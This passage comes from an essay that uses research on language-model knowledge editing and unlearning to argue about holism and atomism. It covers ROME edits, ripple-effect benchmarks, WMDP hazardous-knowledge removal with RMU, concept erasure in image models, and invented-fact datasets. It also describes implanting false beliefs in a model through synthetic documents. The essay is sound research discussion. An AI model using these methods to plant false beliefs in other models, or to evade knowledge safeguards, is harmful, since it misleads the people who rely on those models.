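So knowing where a fact is stored can help a great deal if it is stored in a specific place. But the facts about the invented people were separable because Boglioni and colleagues had put them in separate weights, which ordinary training does not do. They acknowledge that ordinary models may not always store knowledge in a few places.

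In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) think localization can work in ordinary models, and that earlier researchers were looking for the wrong thing. Causal tracing finds whatever parts of the model affect the answer, including the shared parts that turn many different facts into words. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the earlier stage where the model retrieves the fact.

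One of their datasets lists 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal activity at each layer, and selected the layers where accuracy rose sharply. They then gave some of the athletes a different sport by changing only the feed-forward modules in those layers. They tested whether the new sport had replaced the old one by asking about it in a multiple-choice question. In three models with seven to nine billion weights, these edits carried over to the multiple-choice format better than edits guided by causal tracing, and had fewer side effects. Edits guided by tracing were often no better than edits to the whole model.

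This fits the parcel comparison, since changing how a model reads out a fact is like changing the label. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) also supports the idea that knowledge has a location. It identifies sets of weights in two models, with each set corresponding to a concrete concept. Deleting a set removes the associated knowledge, whereas the usual unlearning methods barely change the set and mostly keep the model from using it.

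This evidence suggests that language models are more orderly than Network A but far from a semantic network, which has a separate node for each proposition. Guo and colleagues found the layers where the models look up the sport of any athlete in the dataset. This shows where the models look up one kind of fact, but not how separately they store each athlete's sport.

### Do the consequences follow?

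If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is also in France, and visitors from Seattle need a passport to see it. Early tests of model editing checked whether an edit still worked when the question was reworded and whether unrelated facts stayed the same, but they rarely checked consequences like these. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called RippleEdits to test them.

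One measure of an edit's severity is how many other facts the model must add, change or delete as a result. Changing Rome's country to France is severe, because the Colosseum would then be in France too and Romans would presumably speak French. Adding a brother to the musician Prince's family affects fewer facts.

The benchmark has six criteria, which Cohen and colleagues illustrate with an edit that makes one Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince:

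| Criterion | Question after the edit | What the answer should be |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, because being siblings is mutual |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | It should now include Nicholas's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | They should now include Nicholas, because Prince founded the label |
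| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | They should include Nicholas, because this is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Who are Prince's other siblings? | They should still include Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Cohen and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote rules by hand for 54 relations, such as "mother" and "sibling". They used 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, replacing the true answer with a false one in the last two groups. On average, each edit came with about 19 to 27 questions. They counted only successful edits, and only questions whose original answers the model could give before the edit. A low score therefore can't be due to a failed edit or to the model lacking the related facts.

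Cohen and colleagues tested ROME and two other editing methods, one of them a successor to ROME that can change many facts at once. Average scores ranged from 38% to 66%. Edits usually carried over to other names for the same subject, with at least 86.8% correct in every test. But ROME on GPT-2 scored only 27% on logical generalization and 38% on each kind of compositionality. Scores were especially low for popular subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, logical generalization was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, perhaps because an edit to a well-known subject affects more facts.

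When a ripple effect failed, the edit had usually still changed the model's answer about the related fact, but not to the correct one. Cohen and colleagues examined samples of failures after ROME edits in three models and found that the model kept its old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, it said something like "unknown" or gave a different wrong answer.

Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method that changed no weights. They put the new fact before the question, beginning with "Imagine that". On a seven-billion-weight version of LLaMA, this beat ROME by an average of 29 points. So the model could draw many of the right conclusions from a fact in its prompt that it failed to draw when the fact was edited into its weights. Cohen and colleagues conclude that edits to the weights are mostly superficial.

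All of these models are old, and none was built to reason at length before answering, as current models do. A model that writes out its reasoning can write down the edited fact first and then use it, much as if a user had supplied it. Newer models might therefore infer more from the same edit.

### Which neighbors move

Some related facts do change after an edit, and researchers have tried to predict which. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, look at how the model's weights support each fact. A fact's gradient is a list showing, for every weight, how much a small increase in it would raise or lower the probability of the answer. If two facts have similar gradients, a change that affects one will tend to affect the other. For two facts with questions $q_x$ and $q_y$ and answers $a_x$ and $a_y$, their measure, GradSim, is the cosine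 of the angle between the gradients:

$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

On RippleEdits, GradSim correlated strongly, at up to 0.85, with how well a required change reached a related fact. But two facts can have similar gradients without either implying the other. After Qin and colleagues edited models so that Leonardo DiCaprio was a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The statement and its negation had very similar gradients, so the edit raised the probability of "Syria" after both. The edited models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks. In a bilingual model, edits made in English or Chinese carried over poorly to the other language, and GradSim between the two versions of a fact was close to zero.

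In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) use a simpler measure. They record the model's internal activity at the end of the subject's name, in the last layer that causal tracing identifies as important, and compare two facts by the cosine similarity of these records. Their results cover both collateral damage and the changes an edit requires.

For each of three models, they took 1,000 pairs of facts, edited one fact in each pair, and measured how much the model's predictions about the other fact shifted. Across five editing methods, the rank correlation between their measure and this shift was 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. A layer-by-layer comparison in the same paper gives lower figures for one of the models, Llama 3, from 0.62 to 0.71. Causal tracing didn't help Hase and colleagues decide where to edit, but the layers it identifies seem to be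 a good place to see which facts resemble each other.

Baser and colleagues also mapped the similarities among 11,427 facts. In GPT-J, the most connected fact was Kate Winslet's UK citizenship, which had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. Audrey Hepburn's places of birth, death and burial came next. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links joined facts about different subjects.

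Kate Winslet's citizenship implies almost nothing about most of those 1,257 facts, so a fact's neighbors inside a model are often not its inferential neighbors. An edit seems to spread to facts that the model represents in similar ways, whether or not the edited fact implies them. A holist who ties meaning to patterns of use might expect this, since sentences about where film stars were born look much alike, but a holist who ties meaning to inference can't explain it that way. Both studies found only correlations, so they don't show that similar representations cause the changes.

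### Editing the neighbors too

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) measured both wanted and unwanted changes from five editing methods, including ROME, applied to GPT-J. On average, the edits correctly changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but they also turned right answers into wrong ones for 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

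Huang and colleagues argue that the two problems are linked, because one change to the weights has to serve all the facts. Suppose two facts have keys $k_1$ and $k_2$ and need the values $v_1$ and $v_2$. The edited matrix $\hat{W}$ must satisfy $\hat{W}k_1 = v_1$ and $\hat{W}k_2 = v_2$, so

$$\lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert \leq \lVert \hat{W} \rVert \, \lVert k_1 - k_2 \rVert.$$

If the keys are almost the same but the values must be very different, the inequality can hold only if $\lVert \hat{W} \rVert$ is large. This is the simplest case of a theorem in the paper, and the measurements fit it. Related facts changed correctly more often when their keys were moderately close to the edited one, but very close keys could make the results worse. Facts that should have stayed the same were disrupted more when their keys were closer to the edited one or crowded together.

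The proposed method plans the new values for the edited fact and its consequences together, making smaller changes where facts that must stay are close by. It refuses to make the edit if the plan looks unlikely to work. On 839 edits to Llama 3, it scored 72.1% on logical generalization, compared with 63.1% for the best competing method, and 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 58.7%. But the edited fact itself was successfully changed in 96.2% of cases rather than 99.2%, partly because the method refused 3.7% of requests.

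But the method has to be given the consequences in advance, and it writes them into the model along with the edited fact. So when the model answers correctly about a consequence, it may be repeating a second edit rather than inferring the answer from the first. The model would then be like Abe, who held as a separate belief something that Bob inferred. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite list of consequences can't guarantee correct answers about facts outside the list, and that leaving some consequences out of the edit would make a better test.

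### Documents that take a fact for granted

People seldom learn an important fact from one sentence. They also encounter it in conversations and news reports that take it for granted. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) similarly trained a language model on many model-written documents consistent with a false claim.

They tested how deeply the model believed the claim in three ways. They asked questions that depend on it only indirectly, such as rough estimates several steps away. They challenged the model, or had it scrutinize its own answer, to see whether it would back down. And they checked whether its internal activity represented the claim in the same way as things it had learned normally. Editing particular weights did poorly on these tests, as did putting the claim in the prompt. Training on documents often made the claim behave much like ordinary knowledge, but claims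 that contradict basic facts about the world remained fragile and were represented differently inside the model.

This suggests that a model can learn a new fact properly, but may need to learn many of the fact's inferential neighbors too. It also suggests that how well the model learns the fact depends on its existing beliefs. Holists would expect this, but atomists could accept it.

### What should change?

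All these tests assume that somebody knows which facts should change. *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is often unclear. It points out that model editing is a form of belief revision, which philosophers have studied for decades without agreeing on a solution, and it lists twelve open problems.

An edit can be true in many possible worlds. Cohen and colleagues use the example of an edit that makes London the capital of France. Perhaps France has annexed London, or its government has gone into exile there, or there is a French town called London. Big Ben is in France in the first case but not in the second. The triplet (France, capital, London) doesn't specify which of these the model should assume, just as logic didn't determine whether Nadia should doubt the café's opening hours or Marco's shifts.

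Many consequences are also only probable. Qin and colleagues count "Arabic" as the correct answer to what language DiCaprio speaks after becoming a Syrian citizen. But an American actor who acquired Syrian citizenship would still speak English, so a model that answered "English" would fail this test even though its answer might be better reasoned than the expected one. By contrast, if Nicholas is Prince's sibling, Prince must be Nicholas's sibling, so a model that fails that question is wrong.

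Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have beliefs that one can edit. A model learns from text by people who disagree, and it can write as any of them. It may be more like an actor who can play people with different views about the capital of France than like one person with a single view. An edit might then change what one character says without changing what another says.

To get a clear standard despite these problems, they built an artificial dataset from Wikidata. An ideal reasoner can use Bayes's rule to calculate exactly how probable each related claim in the dataset should be after an edit. Language models fell short of this standard. The right answer is harder to specify outside such datasets. Cohen and colleagues note that changing the capital of France shouldn't affect the population of Poland, but they say they know of no automatic way to determine which other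 facts should change.

### A changed fact or a changed form of words?

ROME can make a model output that the Space Needle is in Paris without changing many of its answers about what follows from that. This may show that models store facts separately, or the edit may have changed only which word follows the tower's name, without giving the model a new belief about where the tower is.

The second reading is too strong. Edits survive rewording, apply to the subject's other names and influence the model's open-ended writing, as in the Pierre Curie and vaccine examples. A missed consequence also doesn't show that a belief is missing, because people miss consequences too. Henry, for example, can learn that his car keys are in the refrigerator and still search the bedroom.

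But Henry would stop searching if someone asked him where the keys were. An edited model can state the new fact when asked and still get its direct consequences wrong. It can often work out those consequences when a user supplies the same fact in the prompt, so poor reasoning doesn't fully explain the failure. A model that answers "Syria" both when asked where DiCaprio is a citizen and when asked where he is not seems to have linked his name to a word without forming a belief about his citizenship. An edit like ROME's seems to produce something between a form of words and a belief. It is an association that many different questions can trigger, but that the model often fails to use in reasoning.

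Successful edits of this kind are weak evidence that beliefs are separable, because it is doubtful that they change a belief at all. Joint editing and training on documents come closer to changing a belief, but they also alter many of the fact's neighbors. This is some evidence that a belief needs some of its neighbors, but it doesn't show that a belief needs all of them, and it doesn't count against the atomist's account of concepts.

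The same doubt applies to removing a fact. Training a model to stop naming Paris as the capital of France may be as shallow a change as training it to say "Lyon".

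## What is lost next to the target?

Knowledge editing usually targets one fact, but developers who worry about misuse want to remove a whole body of knowledge, such as the part of virology that would help someone make a weapon. The main drawback is damage to the model's other knowledge. Graded holism predicts that this damage will be worst near the target, but an atomist can attribute the same pattern to entanglement. If the atomist is right, training a model differently should reduce the damage.

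Some methods remove neighbors on purpose. The one in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), for example, removes supporting facts so that the model can't use them to reconstruct the target.

### A line around hazardous knowledge

The best-known attempt to remove a dangerous subject from a model appears in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The published version of the benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security.

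The questions are a proxy for the most dangerous knowledge, because asking about it directly would have spread it. Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three bands. General science, such as the role of mitochondria in a cell, should stay in the model. Instructions for weapons should be removed, but the benchmark leaves them out. Its questions cover the band in between, the "precursors, neighbors, and components" of the most dangerous knowledge. The plan was to remove the most dangerous band by removing this middle one.

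The line between the middle band and general science was a matter of judgment. Academics and consultants started from descriptions of how an attacker might use a model. They mostly chose knowledge useful for attack, because a model without knowledge of biosafety would be less useful to people who keep laboratories safe. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. The choice was harder in computer security, where most knowledge serves both attackers and defenders. Li and colleagues did not try to remove the chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

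Experts had also flagged 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues kept these as a private test. Both models they tested scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. So unlearning removed the more dangerous knowledge along with its neighbors, as planned. But when a method relies on forgetting to spread in one direction, it may be hard to keep the forgetting from spreading in others.

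Their published method is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). It trains the model a little more, with two aims. When the model reads hazardous text, its internal activity should move in a random direction, and when it reads harmless text, its activity should stay as it was. An early version of the paper describes a similar method, CUT, which moves the activity toward that of a model told that it is a novice in the subject. If $M(x)$ is the original model's activity on a text $x$ and $M'(x)$ is the altered model's, CUT minimizes

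$$\lVert M'(x_f) - (M(x_f) + c\,h) \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert M'(x_r) - M(x_r) \rVert^2,$$

where $x_f$ comes from the forget set, $x_r$ comes from the retain set, and $h$ is the direction from expert to novice. The numbers $c$ and $\alpha$ set how hard the method pushes and how strongly it protects the rest.

The early version gives detailed scores for CUT on two models, Zephyr (7 billion weights) and Yi (34 billion). The school subjects in the table come from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. All figures are percentages, and random guessing would score 25.

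| Questions | Zephyr before | Zephyr after | Yi before | Yi after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Hazardous computer security | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| All MMLU subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

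After the removal, both models scored little better than guessing in virology, a subject that medical students need. Zephyr's average over all subjects fell by only 1.5 points, so the average alone would make the removal look clean. In college biology, Zephyr kept almost all of its score and Yi kept most of its score.

One reason is that nothing in the training protected the model's knowledge of virology. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology papers, but CUT worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, because training on related text tended to restore the knowledge that CUT had just removed.

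They also tried CUT on ordinary school subjects, using Zephyr. Unlearning physics lowered the physics score from 38.8% to 22.2%, but mathematics fell only from 34.6% to 33.5%. Unlearning law lowered jurisprudence from 71.3% to 32.4%, although jurisprudence was supposed to stay. Unlearning economics lowered econometrics from 45.6% to 36.8%. Zephyr's mathematics score started less than ten points above chance, so it had little room to fall. This weakens the support a molecularist might find in the physics result, where mathematics survived the loss of a subject that depends on it and not the reverse.

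Later methods have improved on these results. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports one that removes more hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security than RMU does, with slightly higher MMLU scores.

### Erasing the horse and keeping the donkey

Text-to-image models show the damage more directly. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) tried to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 unable to draw a horse but still able to draw a donkey. They tested 13 removal methods, with dogs, cats, bears, horses and castles as the targets.

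Blocking the word "horse" isn't enough to keep horses out of the pictures, since a request for a jockey at the racetrack also tends to produce one. Wang and colleagues therefore requested each target both by name and by describing its usual surroundings. They also requested related and unrelated things, and used a classifier to label all the pictures.

The most aggressive method, STEREO, almost eliminated the targets. They appeared in 0.2% of pictures when the prompt named them and 3.5% when it referred to them indirectly, compared with 58.7% for indirect prompts in the original model. But the altered model drew recognizable neighbors only 18% as often as before, and unrelated things 71% as often. UCE spared neighbors best, keeping 89% of them, but the target still appeared in about a fifth of pictures when the prompt named it. None of the 13 methods both suppressed the named target more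 than 90% of the time and kept more than 80% of its neighbors.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to overlap between concepts inside the model. They recorded the model's internal activity halfway through the drawing process for many prompts. The activity for each prompt is a point in space, and the points for one concept form a region. The overlap $\kappa$ is the share of the target's region that also belongs to other concepts. They estimated it by counting how many of the target's points lay close to a point from a neighboring concept.

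| Target | Overlap $\kappa$ | Neighbors that survived STEREO |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8% |

They also proved that, under certain assumptions, overlap makes some damage unavoidable. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability that the target still appears, whatever the prompt. Let $\gamma$ be the average distance that the erasure moves the model's activity on prompts for other concepts, and let $L$ be the most that the probability of drawing something can change per unit of movement. Then

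$$\gamma \geq \frac{\kappa\,(1 - \varepsilon)}{L}.$$

Suppose a prompt always produced a horse before erasure, and that probability must now fall from 1 to at most $\varepsilon$. The activity then has to move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. A share $\kappa$ of the region where this happens also belongs to donkeys and other concepts, so their activity moves too. If there is any overlap, no method can erase the target perfectly and leave everything else unchanged.

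If a horse and a castle are erased equally thoroughly, the minimum movement is three times as large for the horse, since 0.81 is three times 0.27. STEREO did move the activity for the horse's neighbors about three times as far as the activity for the castle's neighbors.

The limit is weaker than it looks because it concerns how far the model's internal activity moves, and a small movement need not spoil a picture of a donkey. Also, $\kappa$ is a share of the target's region while $\gamma$ is an average over prompts for other concepts, so the proof needs a further assumption to connect them. $\kappa$ also depends on when it is measured. The castle's overlap is 0.27 halfway through the drawing process but 0.77 at an earlier step. Wang and colleagues rely only on the ranking of the targets, which was much more stable.

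Some of the damage is to subtypes of the target. The neighbors of "dog" include puppies and labradors, which are dogs, and those of "horse" include mares and foals. A model that can still draw a labrador can still draw a dog. Mares alone give "horse" an overlap of 0.78, almost the full 0.81. By contrast, a palace or a fortress need not be a castle. So the table may partly show that a model can't lose a kind and keep its subtypes, which atomists and holists both accept.

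Donkeys and zebras are a fairer test, and STEREO visibly damaged pictures of both when the target was a horse. The trend also held, but more weakly, for snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars. As overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83 among these five targets, average survival across four methods fell steadily from 65.0% to 58.8%. Overlap seems to matter, but much less than STEREO's results for dogs and castles suggest.

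### Facts with nothing in common

It is hard to tell whether two real facts are inferential neighbors or merely similar. Invented facts avoid this problem. In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) wrote five documents about 120 invented professors, giving each professor 20 attributes, including a birthplace, an office number and a hobby. All five documents describe the same 60 professors, but each document has its own style, such as an interview or a list. Each document also describes 12 professors who appear in none of the others.

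The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on all five documents, then used nine unlearning methods to remove one document. By the strict definition of unlearning, the model should lose its knowledge of the 12 professors who appear only in that document but keep its knowledge of the 60 shared ones, because the other four documents also describe them. To see what successful unlearning would look like, the researchers trained another model on only those four documents.

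Every method scored below the retrained model, by 25% to 66% on the shared professors and by 18% to 40% on professors who appeared only in the other documents. General abilities, such as arithmetic and reading, fell by only 1% to 12%. The models also retained much of what they should have lost. On a scale of 0 to 100 for how closely answers matched the right wording, they scored between 24 and 55 on the 12 professors, compared with 5 for the retrained model.

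The exact sizes of the losses depend on the design, because Jeung and colleagues stopped each method once the score on professors from the other documents fell below 70, which made some damage to those professors certain. The damage to the shared professors is also partly direct, since they appear in the forget set. The contrast with general abilities is still informative, because the professors from the other documents weren't inferential neighbors of the forgotten ones. One professor's office number implies nothing about another's hobby. The facts about the two groups were just of the same sort and answered the same sort of questions.

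Removing one fact can also damage a model's recall of unrelated facts that have the same answer. A model trained not to give "the U.S.A." as Tom Cruise's country of citizenship may become less likely to give that answer whatever the question. It might then fail to name Andy Warhol's country, although Cruise's citizenship implies nothing about Warhol's. In *FaithUn*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a test for this problem from 664 facts about famous people and 4,671 questions that share an answer with one of those facts.

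Their test also includes 1,714 questions that a model should no longer be able to answer, such as which continent Cruise's country is in. They found that existing methods don't reliably remove facts that depend on the target while keeping facts that only resemble it. Their own method, which changes only the units that matter for the fact in its context, did considerably better.

The questions about continents assume that a model made to forget a fact must also forget what follows from it. But someone could forget which country Cruise is a citizen of and still remember that it is in North America. In the AGM model too, a belief can be given up while one of its consequences is kept. An AI model that still answers "North America" may therefore have forgotten Cruise's citizenship correctly.

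Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement*, likewise observe that unlearning can harm the retained examples most like the forget set. They reduce this harm in two steps. They first raise the model's error on the forget set while protecting less related retained examples, then restore performance on the closely related ones without bringing back what the model has unlearned.

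### Keeping a concept but not its misuse

Often the target is a behavior rather than a concept or a set of facts. A bank might want a model that can explain to its staff how fraud works but won't write a fraudulent letter, and both tasks require the concept FRAUD. Benchmarks that test harmful knowledge on one topic and general ability on others can't show whether a model has lost the concept altogether.

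Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, tested this with 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples. The two examples in each pair use the same concept, drawn from a set of 68 that includes encryption, robotics and surveillance. They trained four models on both halves of every pair, then used four unlearning methods to remove the harmful halves. Another language model rated the answers for harmfulness and helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. They call the average helpfulness minus the average harmfulness "contextual separation". A model would score poorly if it answered everything or if it had lost the concepts.

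Of the four methods, RMU separated the two uses best in three of the four models. On the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it scored 0.31, compared with 0.62 for a model trained only on the harmless examples. RMU's answers were less helpful (0.52 against 0.67) and more harmful (0.21 against 0.05). The crudest method, which makes the harmful text less probable while training on the harmless text, reduced helpfulness to 0.22 in the same model.

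How well the two uses were separated depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. In the smallest model, a version of Qwen 2.5 with three billion weights, automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods. In Llama, it was among the three worst for all four. If the difficulty came from the concept alone, it should have been similar in both models. RMU also did better in larger versions of Qwen, with its score rising from 0.26 at three billion weights to 0.53 at 32 billion.

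The comparison has weaknesses. An older model wrote the harmful answers and a newer one wrote the harmless ones, so a method might have separated them by style. Kale and Harris also left out concepts they considered inherently malicious, such as bioterrorism, so their results concern moderate harms like fraud and disinformation. But the model trained only on the harmless examples shows that a model can use these concepts well without learning their misuse from the harmful ones.

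### Training biology apart from the rest

All these studies start from existing models, in which a subject close to the target in meaning is usually also close to it in the weights. To learn which kind of closeness matters, researchers have to change how entangled the subjects are in the weights while keeping the subjects the same. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) did this with biology in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*.

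The experiment used six small language models, each with 254 million weights, trained on the English Wikipedia. The forget set was every article classified as biology, about 3.7% of the text. A second group covered the adjacent subjects of medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences. Everything else, including geography and unrelated sciences, was the retain set.

The models differed in how much of their training used selective gradient masking, a technique that steers what a model learns from chosen texts into a small reserved set of weights. One model was trained without it, and the others used it for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their training, or for all of it. The technique is meant for removing knowledge, but Wybitul and colleagues used it only to produce models in which biology was entangled with other knowledge to different degrees.

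To check that it had worked, they recorded each model's internal activity on 1,024 passages from each group of articles and compared the resulting clouds of points. By three measures, biology was further from the other subjects in the models with more masking. The largest change came between the 40% and 60% models. Biology's distance from its adjacent subjects grew about two-thirds as much as its distance from the retain set.

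They then had all six models unlearn biology by three methods:

- Weighted gradient ascent makes biology text less probable, especially the words the model predicts most confidently, while continuing to train on the retain set.
- Weight divergence regularization also trains on the retain set, while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values.
- RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on biology text and holds it steady on the retain set.

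Wybitul and colleagues compared the models at equal forgetting. Comparing them after a fixed amount of training could mislead, because a method that causes more forgetting will usually cause more damage too. They measured each model's loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the word or part of a word that actually comes next. Forgetting counted as equal when each model's loss on biology had risen 0.4 above its own starting value. At that point, the typical value of $p$ on biology had fallen by about a third, because $e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$.

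At that point, the most entangled model had lost about four times as much retained knowledge as the most separated ones under both gradient ascent and RMU. Under weight divergence it had lost about 1.3 times as much, and the differences were small enough that chance may explain some of them. RMU did very little damage to the retain set in any model, and the model with 20% masking did about as well under it as the most separated ones, which doesn't fit the pattern.

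The models lost more knowledge of adjacent subjects than of distant ones. This is partly because adjacent subjects are closer to biology, and partly because the unlearning methods actively protected the retain set but never trained on the adjacent subjects. Separation helped here too. Under gradient ascent, the most entangled model lost about four times as much adjacent knowledge as the most separated ones. The order was the same under weight divergence, though the differences were again small. RMU produced no clear order, but its losses may have been too small to compare.

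Wybitul and colleagues caution that changing how the models were trained may have altered more than their entanglement. For example, the heavily masked models might store all their knowledge in a different way that happens to make biology easier to remove. The texts and unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so they can't explain why the results differed. The models are also tiny by present standards, and nobody knows whether the factor of four would hold in a large one.

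### Similar subjects or shared weights?

Most of the damage in these studies is near the target, which fits both graded holism and the atomist's appeal to entanglement. Performance drops more on virology than on college biology, and more on donkeys than on unrelated things.

Graded holism about inference predicts that damage will follow inferential links, but the studies that separate inference from mere resemblance don't support this. Models made to forget some professors also lost facts about unrelated ones, and unlearning one person's country can affect another person's. These results, like the edits in Baser and colleagues' experiments, fit a holism based on patterns of use better than one based on inference.

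The biology experiment is harder for holists to explain. All six models were given the same articles, in which cells and viruses are related to medicine in the same ways, but under gradient ascent the damage to medicine differed between models by a factor of four. If those relations alone determined how much of medicine a model must lose with biology, the damage should have been about the same in every model. So the size of the damage depends partly on how a model has learned its concepts, as the results for automation in Qwen and Llama also suggest.

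A holist might answer that the separated models have different concepts. On this view, a concept depends on the links a model has actually formed, and masking may have weakened the links between biology and medicine. VIRUS would then be a slightly different concept in those models, and easier to remove because less depends on it. Wybitul and colleagues measured how well their models predict text, but not whether a separated model can still reason from a fact about viruses to one about vaccines. If it can, the holist's answer fails. Otherwise, the model had already lost some of the connections between the two subjects before unlearning, and the measured damage doesn't include that loss.

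Even the most separated models lost some of the knowledge they were meant to keep. A holist could say that this loss occurred because the concepts of biology and the other subjects depend on each other. But the separation was never complete, since medical articles contain a lot of biology that nobody had labeled, and every model learned from them too. An atomist can therefore attribute the loss to the incomplete separation.

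## Can a removed fact be worked out again?

An unlearning method that did no collateral damage would have a different weakness, because it would leave in place every supporting fact from which the model could infer the target again. Most studies of this problem measure whether the supporting facts survive, but very few test whether the model itself can use them to infer the target.

### How much has to go

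In the invented family from Wu and colleagues, Camila Flores is married to Xavier Ross, and Xavier is Wyatt Ross's father. A model that keeps both facts can work out that Wyatt is Camila's child, so to deeply unlearn that, a method also has to remove one of them. Removing both would work too, but the model would lose a fact it could have kept.

A minimal deep unlearning set is one with nothing to spare. Let $K$ be the facts in the model, $R$ the rules, $k$ the target and $\Omega$ the deductive closure (a set of facts plus everything the rules derive from it). A set $U^*$ is minimal if

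1. removing it blocks the target: $k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U^*, R)$, and
2. removing any smaller part of it does not: $k \in \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$ for every $U \subsetneq U^*$.

Camila's family has two minimal sets. One contains the target and the marriage, and the other contains the target and the fact about Wyatt's father. As with the incisions in kernel contraction, logic doesn't determine which to choose.

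The sets are larger in larger families, because the supporting facts can also be inferred from other facts. If the model also stores the fact that Xavier's child is Wyatt, it can infer who Wyatt's father is, so removing only the fact about the father is not enough. In Wu and colleagues' invented families, removing one fact can mean removing more than ten. Finding the best set is computationally very hard in general, so they used a program that makes random choices to find several. For more than half of the facts, the program found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets.

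They score a method on two measures. Suppose it has actually removed the facts in $U$. Recall is the largest share of any minimal set that it removed, and accuracy is the share of all the other facts that it left alone:

$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}, \qquad \text{Accuracy} = \frac{|(K \setminus U^*) \setminus U|}{|K \setminus U^*|}$$

The second formula uses the $U^*$ that gave the best result in the first. A method that removes only the fact about Camila's child has a recall of one half and perfect accuracy.

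Recall can make a failed removal look nearly successful. Any removal that blocks the target contains a complete minimal set, so its recall is 1. If recall is 0.8, the target still follows from the remaining facts, unless the program missed the right minimal set.

### A hundred invented relatives

Wu and colleagues ran their 2024 experiment on models that are now old. They considered using real facts, but the databases had too many gaps. Some listed one country as another's neighbor but not the reverse. So they invented 100 people across four generations, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts such as birthplaces and jobs, and wrote 48 rules for deriving one relationship from others. As printed, two of the rules count a child's husband or wife as a child too, which adds routes for deriving relationships that don't exist in real families.

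They trained four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights each, on these facts. Then they picked 55 family relationships and used four unlearning methods to remove them one at a time. The simplest method, gradient ascent, makes the target less probable.

Gradient ascent could remove the target fact itself with little other loss. But no method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy in any model. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 did best, with an average recall of 0.75 when accuracy had to be at least 0.8, and an accuracy of 0.77 when recall had to be at least 0.8. Even with an accuracy of 0.8, making the model forget who one woman's child is would cause a large loss. If the minimal set has ten members, the model would lose 138 of the other 690 facts.

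The methods had no real chance of doing better, because they trained only on the target, with no information about the supporting facts. They could remove those facts only through spillover, which usually counts as collateral damage. As in the experiments with invented professors, the spillover was greater for facts that resembled the target. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 in the two larger models, those models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. The experiment shows that deep unlearning doesn't happen as a side effect of training on the target alone, but a method that is given the facts to remove might still succeed.

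### Real facts and an outside judge

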